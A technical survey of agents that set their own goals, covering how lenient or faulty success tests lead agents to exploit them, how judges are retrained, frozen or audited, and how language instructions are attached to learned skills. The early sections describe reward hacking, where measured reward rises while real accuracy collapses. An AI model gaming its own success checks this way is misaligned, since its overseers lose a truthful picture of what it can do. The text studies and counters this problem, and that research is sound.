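An agent that sets its own goals uses its measured success rates to choose what to practise next. If its true success rate at a goal is $p$, a faulty test gives a measured rate of $f + Jp$, where $f$ is the fraction of failures the test counts as successes and $J$ is the fraction of successes it correctly counts as successes, minus $f$.

Such an agent may drift towards goals with lenient tests because they are easy to pass, depending on how it chooses its goals. The table scores four goals using the rule that multiplies learning progress by one minus the success rate. For simplicity, all four tests accept every real success.

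| Test | True success | Failures accepted | Measured success | Value of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% → 30% | 0% | 20% → 30% | 0.070 |
| Always lenient | 20% → 30% | 40% | 52% → 58% | 0.025 |
| Agent is learning to exploit it | 10% | 10% → 40% | 19% → 46% | 0.146 |
| Agent already exploits it | 10% | 95% | 95.5% | 0 |

A test that is always lenient makes its goal less attractive to the agent, because it overstates the agent's competence and hides part of its real progress. The agent prefers the goal whose test it is just learning to exploit, since that looks like rapid progress. If it picked goals in proportion to apparent progress, that goal would get 60% of its practice.

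Once the agent passes the faulty test almost every time, its measured progress stops and it moves on to other goals. It now counts the goal as mastered and has no reason to return, although it still fails at the actual goal nine times out of ten. If a language model keeps writing new goals, the agent may find another test to exploit. If many tests share a flaw, a trick learned on one goal works immediately on the others, so the agent may skip a whole family of skills without learning them. A predictor like MAGELLAN's could make this worse by also predicting inflated success rates for goals with similar wording.

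Other ways of choosing goals lead to other distortions:

- **Highest reward:** An agent that simply picks the goals with the highest measured success would settle on lenient tests for good. This is the trivial-success problem again, with the choice of goals in place of the choice of test.

- **Rarely solved tasks:** The reward for proposing puzzles in *Absolute Zero* favours tests that are too *strict*. If the solver is right half the time but a faulty test rejects three quarters of its correct answers, the measured success rate is 0.125. The proposer then earns 0.875 instead of 0.5.

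This argument rests on the formulas. An experiment could test it directly by giving an agent some goals with deliberately faulty success tests and recording which goals it practised. The closest evidence on the choice of tasks is a finding that Zhang mentions from other work. In self-improving agents, a judge that passes too much can disable the step that selects training material without changing the average scores.

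The evidence is better on what happens when nobody corrects the judge. Gupta and Joshi point out that errors an independent check would have exposed become systematic instead.

In some experiments, a language model answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. This works surprisingly well at first. In one study, only 37% of the most common answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers also differed from the most common one and so correctly received no reward. On small sets of questions, this training can help a lot. In a longer run on a large set, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another run, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training reward rose.

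These experiments support the claim that a judge can deteriorate unnoticed without outside correction. Because the models did not choose their questions, the experiments do not show which goals an agent would drift towards.

### Updating, freezing and checking the judge

If a policy has learned to hold the can above the bin, the obvious remedy is to train the success classifier on some of these attempts, labelled as failures. AGILE and VICE both do this with the agent's latest behaviour, but AGILE's filter discards the failures that the classifier scores highest.

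*WMPO* (2025) trains its judge on clips from failed attempts and from the unfinished parts of successful ones. It counts an attempt as a success if *any* clip in it scores above a threshold. If each clip had a 1% chance of a false positive and the errors were independent, the judge would pass a failed attempt of 50 clips about 39% of the time. The real figure would be lower because errors on overlapping clips are far from independent, but the threshold still has to be strict enough to limit false positives over the whole attempt. *WMPO* sets it by testing on separate data.

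Guo and colleagues measured how much an agent's own failures help train their video model, rather than the judge. When trained only on expert demonstrations, the video model predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. When it was also trained on the robot's own attempts, it made this mistake only once, but it wrongly predicted failure for four of 30 successful interactions, up from two.

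For language models, Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge on the kinds of answer it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A new search still found answers that the retrained judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Training on new negative examples therefore works against known errors, but someone has to keep looking for new ones.

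A frozen judge can't raise the agent's reward by becoming more lenient, and success rates from different weeks remain comparable. But the policy can still exploit the judge's existing errors, as Gumbsch and colleagues' arm did with a frozen vision-language model. Gupta and Joshi compare studies in which a model is rewarded for confidence in its own answers. Rewards from a frozen copy of the model became exploitable after about 100 steps, while those from a copy updated along with the policy held up through a 150-step run. In longer runs in other studies, training with an updated copy also collapsed.

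An agent that chooses its own goals should probably keep the judge fixed for a while, then retrain it on newly labelled attempts. The agent should then rescore its old attempts with the retrained judge. Otherwise it would mistake a change in the judge for a change in its own skill and choose its next goals based on that mistake.

Outside checks have the strongest support because they supply information the judge lacks. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) compares imagined videos with real executions and trains an auditor to recognise when the predicted reward is too high. The method replaces a training example only if the new one is predicted to be clearly better and the auditor rates it low-risk. On simulated tasks, this raised the robot's success rate by 3 points to 76.25%, and the auditor accounted for about half of the gain. On videos of real robots, the share of selected attempts that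 completed the task cleanly rose from 58% to 70%.

The amount of checking needed depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker every tenth step was enough when the fault had only stopped the model from improving. To prevent a collapse, they needed it every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger. When models graded themselves by their most common answer, correct labels for 20% of the questions prevented collapse only if the researchers chose those questions carefully rather than at random.

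An unreliable extra check can also do harm. Yao and colleagues added a reward for mentioning what is in the image. Reward hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7% when they checked for mentions with a simple keyword search, but fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when they used a strong vision-language model. The two results come from different tasks, so the quality of the check may not explain the whole difference.

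A person can quickly detect a test that is far too lenient by watching a few of the attempts it accepted as successes. If half of the accepted attempts are actually failures, the chance that five chosen at random are all successes is only about 3%. Five videos per goal is still too many when an agent has thousands of goals. The calculation above suggests starting with the goals on which the agent reports the fastest progress, because these will include any goal whose test the agent is learning to exploit.

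## Using self-taught goals to follow instructions

An agent that has taught itself to grow plants is useful to people only if they can tell it what to grow. Its policy takes a goal embedding as input, so something has to turn a person's request into an embedding the policy can use. The difficulty depends on the kind of goals the agent practised.

### Commands in the agent's own words

If an agent already sets its goals as sentences, a command can replace the sentence the agent would have chosen. During training, IMAGINE might pick "grow green tree" for itself. Afterwards, a person can give it the same sentence, and the same policy will follow it without further training.

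However, the agent can only use words it has learned. IMAGINE was never given the word "flower", and its test of success was much less reliable on sentences its partner held back. Teodorescu and colleagues propose letting agents explore text-based worlds, then giving them tasks from existing benchmarks. These worlds describe everything in words, so it is easier to match a goal to an observation than it is with camera images.

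Akakzia and colleagues object that a policy that takes sentences directly has few ways of carrying out each one. When told to put the red block close to the green one, it pushes one towards the other, and if that fails, it tries much the same push again. They built an agent of this kind with 102 instructions as its goals and a perfect test of success. It followed 76% of the instructions on the first attempt. Four more attempts did not help, because it could always move blocks together or apart but could never stack them.

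### Adding language to existing skills

Their own agent, DECSTR, learns to arrange three blocks before it learns any language. It describes an arrangement by nine yes/no facts: whether each of the three pairs of blocks is close together, and whether each block is above each of the others. Only 35 of the 512 combinations are physically possible. The agent picks a combination it has seen before and rewards itself when all nine facts match. Language comes afterwards:

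1. The trained agent pursues its own goals, and a partner describes one change per attempt, such as "get red above green". This yields 5,000 examples, each with a starting arrangement, a sentence and a final arrangement.
2. A generative model learns to propose final arrangements that fit a sentence and a starting arrangement.
3. When a person gives a command, the model proposes an arrangement and the agent pursues it with its existing policy.
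4. If the agent fails, the model proposes a different arrangement.

DECSTR followed 89% of the instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five. When it repeated an instruction 50 times, it produced 15.6 different arrangements on average. It can also combine instructions: for "and", it keeps only the arrangements that fit both. Success on such logical combinations was 74% at the first attempt and 94% within five. Five independent attempts would have given about 99.9%, so some combinations must have defeated the agent repeatedly. (The comparison with the direct agent may be unfair. Akakzia and colleagues give 14,000 training episodes for that agent, whereas DECSTR needed 1.2 million to reach 95% success on its own goals. One of these numbers may be a misprint.)

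The nine facts work well as a link between words and blocks. When the generative model had to produce exact block coordinates instead, it found at most 6% of the arrangements that fitted a sentence. But people chose the nine facts, and none can express "left of". DECSTR also judges success by comparing the blocks with the proposed arrangement, not with the sentence, so the agent would count reaching a wrongly proposed arrangement as a success. Between 1% and 7% of the proposals did not fit the sentence, depending on how much of the situation was new.

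When goals are camera images, a system can follow an instruction by first turning it into a picture of the goal. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) builds on RIG to train a policy that reaches visual goals without supervision, then trains a second policy to turn instructions into such goals. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, use an image-editing model for this step. Their system, SOAR, generates an image of how the scene should look a little later, and the robot tries to reach it for 20 steps before it gets the next one.

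Five robot arms practised in this way for about 120 robot hours, on tasks that a vision-language model selected. Average success over ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%. On six of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared SOAR with a policy that learned directly from sentences by cloning:

| Training data | SOAR | Cloning from sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 33% | 0% |
| Plus practice in the same scene | 58% | 32% |
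| Plus practice in all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

Their explanation is that hindsight relabelling makes SOAR less sensitive to false positives. If the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt to open a drawer, cloning from sentences trains the policy to repeat those movements when told to open a drawer. SOAR instead uses an image the robot reached as the goal, so the example is correct even when the judge is wrong, and the judge's errors affect only which attempts SOAR trains on.

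Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, go through a whole video instead of one picture. A video model generates the behaviour that a sentence describes, and an image search replaces each frame with the most similar one from the agent's past. The agent has learned features $\varphi(s)$ of its states, along with policies indexed by a vector $z$. It averages the features over the retrieved states,

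$$z = \mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}\left[\varphi(s)\right]$$

where $\rho^E$ is the distribution of those states, and runs the policy with that vector. This takes about 25 seconds per command, compared with three to five hours of training for the closest rival. If the video or the image search goes wrong, a person can see where. On a simulated walker whose head and legs look almost the same, for example, the search sometimes confused them.

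### One embedding for instructions and images

*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids generating images by giving instructions and images the same kind of embedding. The method, GRIF, has a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ and two encoders that can supply $z$. One encoder, $f(\ell)$, takes an instruction $\ell$. The other, $h(s_0, g)$, takes an image of the starting scene, $s_0$, and an image of the goal, $g$.

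The second encoder needs the starting image because instructions usually describe a change. A picture of a pan on the left of a table fits "move the pan to the left" only if the pan started further right. To build this encoder, Myers and colleagues start from CLIP, which takes one image at a time. They copy the weights of its first layer for the second image and halve both sets, which keeps the layer's output in its usual range.

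Training then pulls each instruction towards the images from its own episode and away from those of other episodes. For one instruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(\ell), h(s_0,g))/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(\cos(f(\ell), h(s_0,g))/\tau\right) + \sum_{i}\exp\left(\cos(f(\ell), h(s_i,g_i))/\tau\right)}$$

where the pairs $(s_i, g_i)$ come from other episodes and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. A second term does the reverse and picks the right instruction for a pair of images. Suppose $\tau = 0.2$, the right pair has a cosine of 0.8 and two wrong pairs have 0.3 and 0.1. The right pair gets a probability of 0.90 and the loss is 0.11. If one of the wrong pairs shows another task in the same kitchen and has a cosine of 0.7, the probability falls to 0.61 and the loss rises to 0.49.

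These difficult comparisons were necessary because, with random negatives, the encoders often ignored the task and just matched instructions to scenes, as He and Myers (2023) explain in *Goal representations for instruction following*, a shorter account of the same work. The team therefore took up to half of the negatives from the same scene.

The full procedure uses a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one:

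1. The encoders learn from 7,000 episodes with written instructions.
2. The policy learns by cloning from these and 47,000 further episodes without instructions. For an unlabelled episode, the goal is either its final image or an image from somewhere in the middle.
3. After training, a person gives an instruction, and $f(\ell)$ supplies the embedding.

If the encoders place "put the knife on the cloth" close to images of a knife ending up on a cloth, the policy has already trained on similar embeddings, even if no labelled episode shows that task. An autotelic agent could add its own practice to the unlabelled data. In GRIF, most episodes were human demonstrations and the rest came from a scripted policy. The experiment therefore shows how to attach language to goal-reaching skills, but it does not show that self-set goals produce the right skills.

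### What the robot could do

Myers and colleagues gave a real robot arm 15 instructions across three scenes and tested each instruction five or ten times. The table shows the success rate for each scene, averaged over its tasks.

| Method | Scene A (8 tasks) | Scene B (3 tasks) | Scene C (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIF | 74% | 87% | 90% |
| Simpler alignment, without CLIP | 34% | 33% | 75% |
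| Shared policy, no alignment | 19% | 27% | 55% |
| Cloning from labelled episodes only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A person judged every attempt by fixed rules. A pan counted as on the towel if any part of it was, but an attempt failed if the robot tried to grasp the wrong object and moved it. Myers and colleagues describe all 15 instructions as unseen, while He and Myers call them a mix of familiar and new ones. The results may therefore be weaker evidence about new instructions than they seem.

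When GRIF learned from the labelled episodes alone, its success rate in scene A fell to about 48%, mainly because the robot handled objects less well. The unlabelled data thus improved the robot's movements, while the labelled data taught it what instructions mean. Learning what instructions mean took fairly few labels. Given an instruction and 256 pairs of images, the encoders ranked the right pair among the top five 86% of the time with 7,000 labels and 52% with 1,000, compared with 2% for guessing.

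The evidence for including the starting image is inconsistent. According to the text, a version that saw only the goal image failed almost completely. In the detailed results, that version scores 41% in scene A and the version without CLIP fails almost completely, so the two columns may have been swapped.

GRIF is also unsuited to instructions about *how* to do something, because pouring water slowly produces the same first and last images as pouring it fast.

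### Successors from 2025 and 2026

GRIF learned from single tasks and struggles when an instruction combines several. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss term that also aligns each state with later states in the same episode. If one episode leads from a closed drawer to an open one and another from an open drawer to an empty one, the open drawer links the two. The resulting method, TRA, needs no planner to divide up the task.

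TRA succeeded in 83% of attempts at instructions such as "put the food items in a container", compared with 43% for the best of the other methods. When the steps had to happen in order, as in opening a drawer to take something out, the rates were 60% and 33%. GRIF, which is TRA without the extra term, completed none of these tasks. Contrastive reinforcement learning, however, did better than TRA in a simulated maze whose training data did not require joining short routes together, reaching 83% of the goals while TRA reached 35%.

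*DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled data to learn a world model, which predicts the results of the robot's actions. The data come from people moving objects around without a set task, and only a small part has instructions. The policy then trains inside the model and earns a reward for staying close to a demonstration. On a test with chains of five instructions, the policy completed 2.52 on average, versus 2.34 for a similar method. In an environment missing from its training data, it completed 1.30, about twice as many as a policy trained by behaviour cloning.

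Other work attaches language to a learned space of behaviours. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) first trains an embedding of demonstrations to predict their rewards, then aligns sentences with it, because ordinary text embeddings did not contain enough information to specify a task. *Plan, Don't Pose* (2026) does something similar for a *behavioural foundation model*, a policy that, like the agent in *RLZero*, has learned a wide range of movements from data and uses a vector to select among them. As part of a trend in the opposite direction, *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) pairs every training frame with a caption and finds that the kind of caption matters as much as having one.

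### Judging an agent that sets its own goals

Giving an agent instructions also tests what it has learned. The success rate an agent measures for itself depends on its own test of success, which may be wrong. DISCERN, for example, learned to match the view in a goal image without going to the place it shows. An outside party therefore has to choose the goals and judge the results.

*RLZero* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Sikchi and colleagues measured how closely each agent's states matched the frames retrieved for the generated video, which is the match their own method aims for. They also asked GPT-4o whether each behaviour fitted the instruction better than a baseline's. For a four-legged robot's handstand, *RLZero* scored 51 on the first measure and a rival scored 4, but GPT-4o preferred the rival to the baseline in four of five runs and *RLZero* to the baseline in three.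 Five runs are too few to rank the methods, but a close match to the video does not prove that the handstand was good. Over all 25 tasks, *RLZero* won 83.2% of its comparisons with the baseline and the closest rival won 76.8%, a difference of eight wins in 125.

In their survey, Colas and colleagues say that people should ideally set goals for a trained agent themselves and look for what it does well. Since this is subjective and makes agents hard to compare, they also list several proxies:

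| Proxy | What researchers measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out goals | Success on goals kept out of training | Skills the researchers did not think of |
| Exploration | States visited, or interactions they consider interesting | Whether the agent can repeat the result on request |
| Transfer | How fast and how well the agent learns a later task | Skills that this task does not use |
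| Internal inspection | Which goals the agent generates and how it represents them | Whether it can achieve them |
| Robustness | Learning despite distractions and impossible goals | Whether the remaining skills are useful |

Testing an agent on held-out goals comes closest to testing whether it can follow instructions, but the agent's designers usually choose those goals. IMAGINE's 64 held-out sentences use the same simple grammar as the others, so they do not show how the agent would handle a request in a stranger's words. Interaction counts include accidents, such as knocking over a tower that the agent could never knock over on purpose. A good result in a transfer test may come from a better learning algorithm rather than earlier practice, so the test needs to compare the agent with an otherwise identical one that learns the later task from scratch.

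Human inspection can reveal skills that are not on any list, but people have time to inspect only a few of an agent's goals. They also tend to adapt their requests once they know what the agent can do, which is a sensible way to discover its strengths but hides the requests it would have failed.

### Large repertoires with gaps

An agent can master thousands of goals and still fail to do what a person wants, either because it never learned the skill or because the person has no way to ask for it.

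*BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a humanoid robot controller that learned by unsupervised reinforcement learning and takes a movement, a target pose or a reward as its prompt. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that the network for turning prompts into commands takes input only about the robot's own body, so no prompt can refer to a door or a cube. *Latent Jacobian Steer* instead searches for suitable commands directly by testing their physical effects in a simulator.

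Missing skills are harder to deal with, because the agent needs more practice. *RLZero*'s agents learned mostly from data gathered by an exploration method that rewards reaching new states. For the two-dimensional humanoid, Sikchi and colleagues added data from agents trained to walk and run. Without that data, the humanoid would have had less relevant experience for following instructions such as "do lunges". Teodorescu and colleagues expect missing skills to be a problem in any large world and suggest starting the agent off with existing episodes or giving it common-sense knowledge in words.

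Knowledge from human text does not give agents every skill they need either. *BuilderBench* (2025) tests whether agents can learn through exploration to build structures with blocks. Agents based on GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, lacked the ability to explore, plan and make precise movements.

### Guidance or free exploration

The simplest way to avoid gaps is to guide the agent while it learns. SOAR's vision-language model was meant to propose tasks that people find valuable, but it also suggested impossible ones, such as opening a microwave out of the robot's reach. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a list of feasible tasks. The model selects the tasks on this list that fit the current scene, and a formula picks the one the robot has tried least often. The robot then practises that task without supervision.

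DECSTR also had help, although its goals were its own. After an initial period, a program placed ready-made stacks in 30% of DECSTR's scenes and put a block in the agent's gripper half of the time. Without this help, DECSTR learned significantly less. It learned language only after its skills, and *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that a tutor cannot use language to guide such an agent. Akakzia and colleagues want to combine the two phases for this reason.

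The case for free exploration is that nobody knows all future requests. Colas and colleagues warn against making success on later tasks the explicit aim of exploration, because children's play does not prepare them for any particular task. An agent that explores freely can also find things its designers missed, such as the flying blocks on Cloos and colleagues' island. But the chance of a useful discovery depends on the size of the world. In ScienceWorld, the agent whose partner mentioned everything learned none of the goals the researchers cared about.

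No study here trained a guided and an unguided agent for the same length of time and then tested both on the same requests from people. People can add words later with a moderate amount of labelling (DECSTR needed 5,000 descriptions and GRIF 7,000 labelled episodes), but labels cannot make up for skills the agent never practised. These results suggest using guidance mainly to ensure that the agent encounters the objects and situations people care about, while leaving some of its practice time free.
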